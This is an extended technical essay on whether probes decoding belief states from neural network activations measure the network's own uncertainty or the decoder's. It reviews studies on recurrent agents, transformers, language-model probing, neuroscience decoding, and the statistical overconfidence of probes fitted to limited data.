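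An early comparison of this kind, *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020), did not use true states. It trained recurrent networks on fourteen small tasks with known optimal solutions. The network predicted the next observation in ten of the tasks and chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts in the other four. Each episode had 20 steps and its own hidden parameter, such as the bias of a coin.

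The exact posterior over the coin's bias depends only on the number of heads and tails so far. If every bias is equally likely at the start, an ideal observer who has seen h heads in n flips gives the next flip a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. Mikulik and colleagues took such counts as the state of a Bayes-optimal agent. They then trained one small network to translate the recurrent network's memory into that state, and another to translate in the opposite direction. On held-out episodes, they measured the error of each translation and checked whether an agent continuing from the translated state would produce the same output.

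The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents. Translating their memories into Bayes-optimal states also worked well, giving nearly the same outputs. Translating Bayes-optimal states into memories was less reliable, and the researchers think this is because the memories held more than they needed to. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, but the network may store them differently, in which case no function can translate those counts into both memories. This extra detail is harmless here because the information loss is zero whenever the memory determines b, whatever else the memory contains.

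In the slot-machine tasks, the translation error was already low before training, which complicates the result. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network ends up in a different internal state for nearly every history, so a flexible translator can recover the counts from a state that effectively just records the inputs. As with Hennig and colleagues' probes, a close match means little unless it is compared with an untrained network's.

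They also built agents that could see only the last few observations, like the agent that remembers one growl but with a longer memory. Short windows hurt performance badly. In some tasks a window as long as the episode almost restored it, but in others performance leveled off below that of the recurrent network.

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) repeated the two-way test on a wider set of tasks in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*. The tasks included the tiger problem and a version in which the tiger moves between the doors, so that old growls slowly go out of date. They compared agents that learned from reward alone with agents whose memory also learned to predict upcoming observations and rewards. Both kinds often reached an optimal policy, but the predictive agents' memories were closer to the exact posteriors, so an optimal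 policy is weak evidence that an agent holds the exact posterior.

Kuo and colleagues prefer the two-way test to decoding, which they say "only measures correlations between representations". But the two-way test is too strict for the question of posterior uncertainty. An agent that remembers the order of the flips fails it, even though its uncertainty may be correct.

### Mutual information with the belief

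Lambrechts and colleagues trained five kinds of recurrent network to estimate the long-run value of each action. During training, they measured the mutual information between the network's memory and the exact posterior b, which does not require choosing a particular readout.

Mutual information is hard to compute for vectors of real numbers, so they used an estimator called MINE, which trains a separate network T to score pairs of a memory and a posterior. Some pairs come from the same history and others are mismatched. For any T,

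I(m; b) ≥ E[T] over matched pairs − ln E[e^T] over mismatched pairs

Training T raises the right-hand side toward the true value. With a finite sample the estimate is approximate, but in principle it underestimates the true value.

In the T-Maze, the agent sees at the start whether a treasure lies up or down, walks along a corridor, and must turn toward it at the end. In the basic version its moves always succeed, so the exact posterior puts all its weight on one state. A corridor of length 50 has 102 states that an optimal agent visits equally often, so the posterior carries log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits. The best networks' estimates reached about 6.5 bits. For length 100, the maximum was 7.66 bits and the best estimates were about 7.0.

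These numbers bound the information loss, because a memory can't be missing more information about the hidden state than it is missing about b. The loss is at most H(b) − I(m; b), or about 0.2 bits in the shorter maze and 0.7 bits in the longer one. Part of that may be slack in the estimator. But an ideal observer is never uncertain in this maze, so the result shows that the memories kept track of the state, not whether they can represent uncertainty.

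The harder environments do involve uncertainty. In one version of the T-Maze, the agent moves in a random direction 30% of the time. In Mountain Hike, it crosses a landscape with only a noisy reading of its altitude, and in another variant it also doesn't know which way it is facing. The exact posterior over continuous positions is intractable, so the researchers approximated it with a particle filter and gave the estimator the particles. Across all the environments, networks with more information about the posterior tended to get more reward, with linear correlations between 0.53 and 0.82. But the maximum possible information was known only for the basic T-Maze, so we can't say how much the networks' memories had lost in the other environments.

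The last experiment by Lambrechts and colleagues is the most useful for this view. They added variables that had no effect on the reward. Each variable followed a random walk, and the agent received a noisy observation of it at every step. During training, information about the posterior over the useful variables rose, while information about the posterior over the added ones fell.

The exact and memory posteriors can differ greatly. The walk and the observation noise both have a variance of 1, so the exact posterior settles at a variance of about 0.62. If an agent remembered none of the observations, its memory posterior would have a variance of 50 after 49 steps. The networks were between these extremes. A label-trained probe could describe their remaining uncertainty correctly, but anyone who mistook its output for the exact posterior would conclude that the hidden state is much harder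 to infer from the observations than it is.

### What R-squared measures

Later studies mostly fit a linear map from the memory to b and report R², the share of the variance in b that the map explains on held-out data:

R² = 1 − E‖b − f(m)‖² / E‖b − E[b]‖²

Since p(s | m) is the average of b given m, the error in the numerator splits in the same way as the KL divergence did:

E‖b − f(m)‖² = E‖b − p(· | m)‖² + E‖p(· | m) − f(m)‖²

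The first part is information loss and the second is misfit, both now measured in squared error. Neither can be negative, so an R² close to 1 means both are small compared with the spread of b. A label loss doesn't show this because it also contains H(S | history), and the researcher doesn't know how large that is without the exact posterior.

In the two-listen game, the best possible probe on the agent that remembers one growl gets an R² of 0.745 against the exact posterior, so it misses about a quarter of the posterior's variation. Against the true states, the same probe would get 0.49. Even an ideal observer would get only 0.66, because nobody can predict the rest of the variation in the labels.

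A high R² can still hide serious errors in rare cases. Suppose the agent hears the tiger correctly 99% of the time, listens twice, and again remembers only the last growl. The best probe then has a label loss of 0.056 and an R² of 0.98. Both look excellent, although an ideal observer would have a label loss of 0.015. Yet in the 2% of games in which the growls disagree, the exact posterior is 0.5 and the probe outputs 0.99. These are the only games with any real uncertainty, and they barely affect an average over all games.

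### Belief geometry in transformers

A recurrent network has an obvious place for a belief because all its information about the past passes through one vector. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can instead access every earlier token. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next token in sequences from processes with three to five hidden states. The memory in their experiments was the residual stream, a vector at each position to which every layer adds its output.

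One of the processes, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A distribution over three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The exact posteriors for different token sequences form a fractal in that triangle. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to map the 64 numbers in the last layer's residual stream to the exact posterior, and the predicted points closely reproduced the fractal.

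A regression with 64 inputs might be able to fit almost any pattern, so the researchers ran several controls. When they fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, the error stayed about the same. The fit was poor early in training and improved as the network learned. They also shuffled the posteriors so that each activation's target was the posterior of a different sequence. The map then sent every point to the center of the triangle, as minimizing squared error should when the activations contain no information about the target.

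According to the squared-error formula above, one-hot labels would have produced the same linear map with enough data, and therefore the same fractal, even though every label sits at a corner of the triangle. But without the exact posteriors, the researchers would not have known what shape to expect, so they could not have checked that the fractal was correct.

A second process, Random-Random-XOR, repeatedly generates two random bits followed by their XOR. It has 36 different exact posteriors, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. The regression did poorly on each individual layer but well on all layers together. Distances between the decoded points agreed much better with distances between exact posteriors (R² of 0.95) than with distances between next-token predictions (R² of 0.31), so the network had kept information that isn't needed to predict the next token.

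The result also shows that whether information has been lost depends on what the researcher counts as the memory. When a linear map fits the last layer poorly, the information may still be in an earlier layer, or in a form that a linear map can't read. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves this task perfectly without a linear representation of the posterior.

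Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, extended the method to processes that no finite list of ordinary hidden states can generate. One of them can be described compactly with a single quantum bit, and an ideal predictor's belief is a point inside a sphere. Such a process has no short list of true states to use as labels, so the researcher has to compute the belief directly. Linear maps from transformers and recurrent networks recovered the expected shapes. The error was much higher for randomly initialized networks.

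### Two interacting processes

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) used a harder test in *Beliefs in Feedback*. They generated sequences from two small automata, each with its own hidden state, connected in a loop so that each one's output is the other's next input. They trained a four-layer transformer to predict the automata's joint output over eight-step sequences, and computed the exact posterior for each automaton.

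They fitted a linear probe to 80% of 1,024 sequences and tested it on the rest. After 50,000 training steps the held-out R² was at least 0.992 for both automata. When they shuffled the posteriors between sequences, R² stayed near zero throughout training. A probe for the posterior from two steps earlier in the same sequence also did worse than one for the current posterior, so the probe was not just detecting something constant within a sequence.

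However, the untrained network did surprisingly well. When the two automata swapped roles, R² was already at least 0.83 before training and rose to at least 0.998 after it. This may be partly because the latest token alone carries a lot of information about the hidden state. In the tiger problem, for example, the last growl alone is enough for an R² of 0.745. An R² of 0.83 is therefore very little evidence of learned inference here. The effect of training is clearer in the share of variance left unexplained, which fell from as much as 17% to 0.2% or less.

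The researchers then tested whether the network uses these posteriors, in an experiment they call belief patching. They changed the last layer's activations to match one automaton's posterior from a different sequence, and left the other automaton's posterior alone. They used the Bayes filter to calculate the correct next-token probabilities for the new pair of posteriors. Patching moved the network's prediction about 98% of the way to these probabilities, measured by KL divergence. When they patched in the halfway point between two posteriors, the output was far closer to the Bayesian prediction for that point than to the prediction for either posterior. This is good evidence that the network's output depends on degrees of belief, which decoding alone could not have shown.

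Ehrlich and colleagues had to fit a second regression, from posteriors to activations, to make the patch. Inverting the probe did not work well because probes sometimes pick up minor patterns in the activations that mirror the posterior but have little effect on the output. An R² near 1 shows that the exact posterior is available in the activations, but the network may rely on a different copy of it.

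Patching also failed in some loops. When one of the automata was a simple nonunifilar source, patches closed between 69% and 90% of the gap in three cases, but in the fourth the output ended up farther from the target than with no patch. The researchers don't know why.

All of these studies used processes the researchers wrote themselves, with a few hidden states and short sequences. Shai and colleagues expect the exact calculation to become intractable as the process and the context grow, and Ehrlich and colleagues say the most important next step is to search for beliefs when the correct answer is unknown. A researcher who has only the true states cannot directly measure how much information the memory has lost.

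## The view that the uncertainty belongs to the decoder

If an agent's memory m has lost no information about the hidden state and a label-trained probe fits perfectly, the decoded distribution equals the exact posterior. On the third view of probing, even this distribution is only the experimenter's inference from m, based on thousands of examples of memories paired with true states. The agent may never have calculated a probability, or may have calculated one and not used it.

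### A memory that only records

The clearest case is an agent that stores its raw signals. In the tiger problem, its memory could be a list with one slot per listen, containing +1 for a growl from the left, −1 for a growl from the right and 0 for a listen that hasn't happened yet. The agent doesn't count or compare the growls, and after four listens it opens a door at random.

A label-trained probe can still recover the exact posterior from this list, but the probe performs the Bayesian update, since the agent only stores the growls. A logistic regression with a weight of 1.735 on every slot and no offset adds up the growls and converts the sum into a probability. For left, left, right, left, the sum is 2 and the output is 0.970, which matches Bayes' rule. The information loss and the misfit are both zero.

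The list also doesn't show how reliable the growls are, so the probe had to learn that from the labels. If the experimenter moves the same agent to a world where listening is right only 65% of the time and fits a new probe, the weights fall to 0.62 and the output for the same list falls to 0.775. The memory is the same in both worlds, so the difference can only come from the probes.

The same is true of an agent that stores the net count. The agent's use of a stored 2 connects it with a probability, since the memory itself does not contain the number 0.970. With growls that are 85% reliable, the best policy opens a door at a lead of two. An agent that learned this policy and then moved to the 65% world would still open at two, losing 14.7 points on average each time. A new label-trained probe would correctly output 0.775 at those moments, while the agent acted as would be right at 0.970.

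### The data-processing argument

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, give a general version of this argument. They studied language models, where the probe's target is a property such as a word's part of speech. Their starting point is the data-processing inequality, which says that a calculation on some data cannot add information to it. For an agent, whose memory is a function of its history, this means

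I(S; m) ≤ I(S; history)

If no two histories lead to the same memory, one could in principle recover the history from the memory. The inequality then holds in both directions, so the two quantities are equal and no information is lost.

Pimentel and colleagues assume that this holds for BERT, a language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence, because two different sentences would almost never give exactly the same vectors of real numbers. BERT's vectors therefore contain as much information about parts of speech as the sentence itself, and a perfect probe would do equally well on either. They write that such a probe "provides insights about language and not about the actual representations".

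The argument applies to agents too. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network also has a different internal state for nearly every history. If so, an ideal probe could recover the exact posterior from an untrained network. The ideal conditions in the proof for true labels thus make the probe's output correct but nearly useless for telling a trained agent from an untrained one.

Pimentel and colleagues favor the most accurate probe over weaker ones for estimating mutual information, because misfit makes the estimate too low. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer. They suggest that researchers usually care about how easy the information is to extract, but they leave it to others to define this.

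Their experiments show how far real probes are from perfect ones. They probed for parts of speech in eleven languages, comparing BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's vectors identify the word and its context, so in theory they can't contain less information than fastText's. Yet the estimated information was higher for BERT in only five languages. BERT's largest advantage was 8.8% of the total entropy of the tags, in Korean, while in Turkish the estimate was 4.2% higher for fastText. Since the true difference can't be negative, the Turkish result must come from the probes and the limited data. On a harder task, labeling the grammatical relation between two words, the estimate was higher for BERT in every language, by at most 12%.

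### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself rather than the representation. They noted that if a representation loses no information, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. So they trained probes on a task whose answers the representation could not have encoded. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so a probe could get the tags right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

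Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. They tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large one can memorize almost any assignment of tags to words. Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting, did little to change this. Trained and untrained networks also differed more in selectivity than in accuracy. A linear probe was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on a network with an untrained recurrent layer, but its selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained network.

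Researchers still adapt control tasks to new settings. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patches from early positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by a mean of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe for beliefs could use the same control, because the number of steps since the start often predicts a good deal about the posterior.

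Pimentel and colleagues dispute the reasoning behind control tasks. They argue that a lookup table would do best on the random tags, so selectivity favors probes that are bad at memorizing, even though memorizing words is part of knowing a language. The prompt-based probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the paper had shown the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations, so a probe that is hard to learn gets a worse score.

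For beliefs, there is the further problem that a probe can be selective and still compute the belief itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. But consider the agent that stores a list of growls. After four listens, its list can take 16 values. There are 65,536 ways to label these values "left" or "right", and a logistic regression can reproduce only 1,882 of them. The regression would usually do badly on a control task with random labels, so it would look selective, even though it adds up the growls itself. Control tasks detect memorizing, but the probe needs only this sum to do the Bayesian update in the tiger problem.

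### Encoding and decoding in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute over whether the brain represents probabilities. Lange, Shivkumar and colleagues argue in *Bayesian Encoding and Decoding as Distinct Perspectives on Neural Coding* (preprint 2020; *Nature Neuroscience* 2023) that part of the dispute comes from two different uses of the same words.

Under Bayesian encoding, the brain has an internal model of what causes its sensory input, and neural activity represents an approximate posterior over the model's variables. The definition of this posterior doesn't depend on how the neurons respond. Under Bayesian decoding, the researcher takes the neural responses r as given and asks what an observer could infer from them about a stimulus s, written p(s | r). A label-trained probe does the same with m in place of r, so its output is a decoded posterior.

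Lange and colleagues use a model of the primary visual cortex to show that the same activity can support both descriptions. In the model, the neurons' activity at each moment is a random sample from the posterior over which small oriented features make up an image. An experimenter shows the model a striped pattern and decodes its orientation from this activity. After many samples, the log of the optimal decoder's posterior over orientation is linear in the neurons' average activity, apart from a term that is the same for all responses.

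Uncertainty about the features appears as variability in the samples, whereas the posterior over orientation narrows as samples accumulate, until its width depends only on noise in the image and in the pathway to the neurons. The decoder's weights also depend on the experimenter's choice of stimuli, and stripes of a different width would require new weights. As in the tiger problem, the decoded probability depends partly on things outside the memory.

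Lange and colleagues then consider neurons that represent only a single best estimate of each feature. The decoder still recovers a full posterior over orientation. For a simpler example, suppose a robot stores one number, its best guess at its position along a corridor, and the guess has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 metres. If all positions are equally common, an ideal label-trained probe outputs a bell curve with that width around the guess, even though the robot has stored nothing about the size of its error.

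Evidence that would settle what the brain represents is scarce. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (2024) notes that studies rarely compare several coding schemes directly and that it is often unclear how well their data rule out the alternatives.

### Uncertainty that changes behavior

Defenders of the idea that networks have uncertainty of their own can cite the networks' performance. In *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, Orhan and Ma (2017) trained ordinary networks with a simple error-reducing rule, without probabilities as targets. The networks came close to optimal probabilistic inference in nine common tasks from the study of perception.

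Cue combination shows why such performance requires uncertainty. Suppose one cue puts an object at position 10 with a variance of 1, and another puts it at 16 with a variance of 4. The best estimate weights each cue by the inverse of its variance, which gives 11.2. If the variances are swapped on the next trial, the best estimate is 14.8. A network that gets both right must be using the reliability of the cues on each trial, even though its output and training targets are single numbers. No probe is involved, so the uncertainty can't come from the experimenter's decoder.

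A network could pass such a test by mapping inputs directly to answers, without a posterior it could use for anything else. Orhan and Ma addressed this with a hierarchical version of cue combination. In Nature Communications' *Peer Review File* for the study, a reviewer accepted this version as a test for an implicit representation of the posterior. The study is good evidence that networks can learn to use uncertainty from non-probabilistic training, but it doesn't show that a probe on another network recovers the uncertainty that network uses.

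Walker and colleagues (2020) connected a decoded distribution with behavior more directly. They trained a network on labels to decode a likelihood function from monkeys' neural activity, and the width of that function predicted the monkeys' choices. There would be no obvious reason for this if the width came only from the decoder. But noisy neural activity could both widen the decoded likelihood and make the choices more erratic, even if no part of the brain estimated the noise. The result is stronger evidence if a wider likelihood shifts choices in the same direction as a calculation that uses uncertainty would. Lange and colleagues cite this work among evidence linking neural noise to behavioral signs of uncertainty, but they don't regard any of that evidence as direct support for an internal model.

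An experimenter can also change an agent's memory and observe its behavior, as Ehrlich and colleagues did with belief patching. The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* reports a failed attempt at this. Two agents had to reach separate goals through three corridors, and neither observed the other's goal. A linear probe on one agent's memory predicted the other's corridor at chance level at the start and with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.903 by step five. Adding the probe's direction to the memory slightly changed the agent's immediate action probabilities but left its longer-run behavior unchanged. The post suggests that the policy doesn't use the direction that best predicts the corridor. This is one small experiment, and both agents shared the same weights, but it shows that a probe can predict accurately even when an intervention based on it fails.

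### The belief-action gap

The grid-world study by Okcu and colleagues is a useful test of this view because the prompt shows the whole grid and states whether the agent has the key, which leaves an ideal observer with no uncertainty. The model, gpt-oss-20b, made 3,194 decisions over 200 runs in one fixed 9-by-9 layout. There are 142 valid states, each defined by the agent's position among 39 walkable cells, whether it has the key, and whether the door is open.

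The researchers read activations from the last three tokens of the prompt, before any reasoning, and from the last three tokens of the reasoning, just before the action. Each token has 2,880 activations, so a probe has 8,640 inputs. A small nonlinear network predicted the position, and linear classifiers predicted the key and the door. The researchers multiplied the three outputs and rescaled the products over the valid states. They trained the probes on 80% of the states and held out the other 20%, keeping every occurrence of a state on the same side of the split.

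The table gives the mean entropy of the decoded distributions. Okcu and colleagues report it for all decisions and for held-out states, and the training-state figures are derived from those by subtraction.

| Decisions | Number | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,194 | 1.494 | 2.085 |
| Training states | 2,432 | 1.09 | 1.79 |
| Held-out states | 762 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

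With natural logarithms, an entropy of 1.494 is equivalent to an even spread over 4.5 states, and an entropy of 3.020 to an even spread over about 20. With binary logarithms, the numbers of states are 2.8 and 8.

The model's answers to direct questions suggest that it isn't confused about where it is. For 15 states, the researchers asked it whether each neighboring cell was a wall. It was right every time, while decoding from the activations was right between 73.3% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction and on whether the activations were recorded before or after reasoning. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. Okcu and colleagues warn that each question requires a separate run, in which the model may retrieve information that it didn't use in the original decision. The model was also less accurate on six questions about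 the current state, asked partway through the reasoning, which it answered correctly about 83% of the time.

The state could also be missing from the tokens that the probes read. Before reasoning, this is very unlikely, for a reason the study does not give. The layout is fixed and the prompt contains no earlier steps, so each state always produces the same prompt and therefore the same activations. Unless two different prompts give identical vectors, the vector determines the state, and p(s | m) puts all its weight on one state. The entropy of 1.494 then comes entirely from the probe's misfit. An unrestricted probe with examples of every state would have an entropy of zero.

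The probes' accuracy on their training states also suggests misfit. In 2,465 decisions, the probes were right about position, key and door both before and after reasoning. On held-out states, the position probe was right only 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, so at most about 100 of those decisions can be held-out. The probes must therefore have been right on at least 97% of the decisions from training states. A calibrated forecaster with that accuracy would have a mean entropy below 0.3 nats, or 0.4 bits, but the actual values are much higher, at 1.09 and 1.79. This inference, too, goes beyond the paper, and it assumes that the accuracies refer to the same 762 held-out decisions.

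The split may explain a pattern in the held-out errors. Before reasoning, the position probe's most probable cell was the true cell or next to it 95.5% of the time. If the agent visited some cells in only one combination of key and door, holding out that state removed the cell from the training labels. The probe was then never trained to give that cell any probability, so its closest possible prediction was a neighboring cell.

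Information may be harder to extract from the final tokens after reasoning. Accuracy on held-out states fell from 100% to 89.5% for the key and to 88.6% for the door, and the share of positions within one step of the truth fell to 60.8%. The model can still attend to the grid in its prompt, so the last tokens don't need to contain the position. Its preferred action had usually settled about halfway through the reasoning, and it may have needed little else by the end. But the activations now also vary with the text of the reasoning, so the probes have a harder problem to learn from the same number of decisions. The rise in entropy could come from less information in the final tokens or from this harder learning problem.

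The source of the entropy matters because Okcu and colleagues use the decoded distribution to judge the model's decisions. They inferred how much the model values each state from the actions it chose. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best single action under the decoded distribution minus the expected value of the action the model took. The value of perfect state information is how much more the model could expect to gain if it knew the state before acting. Reasoning lowered the mean gap from 0.467 to 0.268 and raised the mean value of information from 0.214 to 0.314. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the model's actions became more consistent with its beliefs, although the beliefs became less precise.

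A vaguer probe can produce the same pattern without any change in the model. Suppose moving left is worth 1 in one state and 0 in another, moving right is worth the reverse, and the model moves left when it should move right. If the probe gives the true state a probability of 0.95, the gap in expected value between the two moves is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and the value of information is 0.05. If the probe gives it 0.6, the gap falls to 0.20 and the value of information rises to 0.40. The model's mistake is the same in both cases, but it looks more consistent with the model's "belief" in the second.

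Comparing training states with held-out states gives a rough estimate of this effect's size, because the split affects the probes and not the model. The figures for training states again come from subtraction.

| Decisions | Gap before | Gap after | Value of information before | Value of information after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training states | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Held-out states | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

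Before reasoning, the gap is smaller on held-out states than on training states, by almost as much as reasoning reduces it on training states. The value of information is also higher on held-out states, by more than reasoning raises it on training states. The held-out states are few and may differ from the training states by chance. Vaguer probes could explain a good part of the effect of reasoning, but probably not all of it, because reasoning also reduced the gap on held-out states, where the entropy rose by only 0.23.

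Okcu and colleagues caution that decodability gives no direct access to what the model believes, and one of their controls, in a separate four-room grid, illustrates this. A value model fitted to the activations predicted 45.4% of the agent's own actions. When the researchers trained on the same activations with optimal actions as labels instead of the agent's, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The activations contained enough information for a decoder to learn a nearly optimal policy that the agent didn't follow.

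Their interventions also had limited success. The activations of up to 12 tokens at the end of a stretch of reasoning predicted fairly well how decisively the model favored one action (a rank correlation of 0.771, against 0.644 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning). Pushing these activations in a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing all of these tokens' activations with those from another decision produced that decision's action in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. The researchers point out that the model may still use the information even though these edits do not reliably control what it does.

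## Finite data and regularization

A label-trained probe is guaranteed to converge to the memory posterior p(s | m) only with unlimited data. With a limited sample, the best-fitting probe is usually overconfident on new data. The common remedies reduce its confidence but don't guarantee that its output matches p(s | m).

### Ten visits to the same memory

In the tiger problem, a net count of m = 1 means the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85. Suppose a researcher records ten independent visits to m = 1, and the probe is just a table that stores the share of each label for each memory value. All ten labels are "left" with probability 0.85^10, or about 0.20. So in about one data set in five, the table gives "left" a probability of 1. No other output fits those ten samples better, but the loss is infinite the first time the tiger is on the right at m = 1.

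The estimated share becomes more accurate with more visits, but slowly. Its standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / n), which is 0.11 for ten visits, 0.036 for a hundred and 0.011 for a thousand. Posteriors near 0 or 1 need even more data. At m = 3 the exact posterior is 0.995, and there is a 58% chance that all of a hundred visits have the label "left".

A simple fix is to add one imaginary visit with each label, so ten out of ten becomes 11/12, or 0.92. This biases the estimates toward 0.5. Across many data sets of ten visits, the plain table's output averages the correct 0.85, while the smoothed table's averages 0.79. With a thousand visits, the bias almost vanishes.

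### The cost of estimating d parameters

A table works only if memories repeat. When a memory consists of hundreds of real numbers, the probe has to generalize from one memory to another, so it uses all the samples to estimate a shared set of parameters.

Let w* be the parameters with the lowest expected loss and ŵ the parameters fitted to n independent samples. Suppose the probe can represent p(s | m) exactly. Textbook theory, as Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, summarize it, treats ŵ − w* as normally distributed around zero with covariance I⁻¹/n. Here I is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how steeply the expected loss rises as the parameters move away from w*. To second order, the extra loss on new data is

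½ (ŵ − w*)ᵀ I (ŵ − w*)

and its average is ½ tr(I I⁻¹)/n. The trace of a d-by-d identity matrix is d, so

expected excess loss ≈ d / (2n) nats

All of this excess is misfit. The training loss is too low by about the same amount, so the gap between training and held-out loss is about d/n.

For example, if the memory has 100 numbers and the environment has 25 hidden states, a linear probe with a softmax has 24 × 101 = 2,424 free parameters. The researcher needs about 121,000 independent samples to keep the excess below 0.01 nats. With 10,000 samples, the excess is about 0.12 nats, nearly as much as the 0.145 nats that the two-listen agent lost by forgetting a growl.

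The formula is an approximation for n much larger than d, and it can miss rare but extreme losses. For one table entry with ten visits, it gives 0.05 nats, although one in five such entries has an infinite expected loss.

### Steps from one episode

In this formula, n is the number of independent samples, but consecutive steps of an episode aren't independent. The tiger stays behind the same door for the whole episode, so every step has the same label.

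Suppose each game has three listens, and the ten visits to m = 1 come from five games in which the count was 1 after both the first and the third listen. The ten visits then have only five independent labels, so the chance that all ten are labeled "left" rises from 0.20 to 0.85^5, or 0.44.

If episodes have L steps and the errors at any two steps of an episode have correlation ρ, a standard rule of thumb is that n recorded steps are equivalent to about n / (1 + (L − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, with 50 episodes of 20 steps and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 recorded steps are equivalent to about 95 independent ones.

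The same dependence can spoil the held-out test. If step 7 of an episode is in the training data and step 8 is in the test data, both sets may contain nearly the same memory with the same label. A probe that has memorized episodes will then look accurate and well calibrated. Keeping each episode entirely in one set avoids this overlap. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) does the equivalent for text. Its probes predict which of nine positions in a passage the researchers had targeted, and all nine versions of a passage stay in the same cross-validation fold. The paper warns that sentences and concepts can still recur across folds, so the scores don't measure performance on new ones. Splitting by episode has a similar limit if every episode takes place in the same maze.

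### Data that a linear probe can separate

A linear probe with at least as many features as training samples can usually fit every label, including the misleading ones. If the stored memories xᵢ are linearly independent, the equations w · xᵢ = yᵢ have a solution for any labels yᵢ = ±1. Because this w puts every training sample on the correct side, scaling it up always moves the training probabilities closer to 0 or 1 and lowers the loss, so no finite w minimizes the loss.

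In practice, the researcher stops training at some point, so the weights are finite but depend on when she stopped. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that when a linear boundary separates the classes, the direction of the weights converges to the boundary with the largest margin, the one farthest from the nearest training samples. The length of the weight vector grows without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps t. For the samples nearest the boundary, the probability the probe assigns to the wrong label falls roughly as 1/t. Training ten times longer therefore cuts that probability about tenfold, with no new evidence.

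They illustrated the effect with an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Epoch | Weight norm | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The classifier makes fewer mistakes as training continues, but its validation loss more than doubles because it becomes very confident in its remaining mistakes. If the correctly classified images contribute almost nothing to the final loss of 1.18, the misclassified 8.9% have an average loss of about 13 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a million for the true class.

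Soudry and colleagues recommend using validation error, not validation loss, to decide when to stop training. This works for classification, but it is the wrong rule for reading the probe's uncertainty because validation error doesn't measure how confident the outputs are.

Separation can also happen with fewer features than samples. Sur and Candès describe the boundary for normally distributed features. When the labels are coin flips, a linear classifier can almost always separate them if there are fewer than two samples per feature. If the features predict the labels, separation is easier and more samples are needed to prevent it. The linear probes in Okcu and colleagues' grid world had 8,640 inputs and 2,432 training decisions, well inside the separable range.

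Separation does no harm if the memory determines the state, because p(s | m) is then 0 or 1. But a researcher with separable data can't tell this case from one in which the true probabilities are moderate and the sample is too small to show it.

### Overconfidence with several samples per feature

Many researchers would feel safe with five or ten samples per feature. Sur and Candès tested this rule of thumb in simulations with 4,000 samples and 800 features. The data came from a logistic model, so the fitted model had the right form. The true log-odds had a variance of 5, which puts about 95% of the true probabilities between 0.011 and 0.989.

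With five samples per feature, the fitted slopes were too large by a factor of 1.499 on average. With ten, the factor was still 1.168. The estimates were also noisier than textbook theory predicts. In a related simulation with five samples per feature, the weight on a feature with no effect had a standard deviation of 4.75, compared with a predicted 2.66.

Both errors make the probe overconfident. The inflated slopes do so directly. The noise does so because some memories get a high output partly by chance, and their true probabilities tend to be less extreme. Sur and Candès don't report how often an output of 0.9 is right, but the joint distribution of true and fitted log-odds in their theory determines it.

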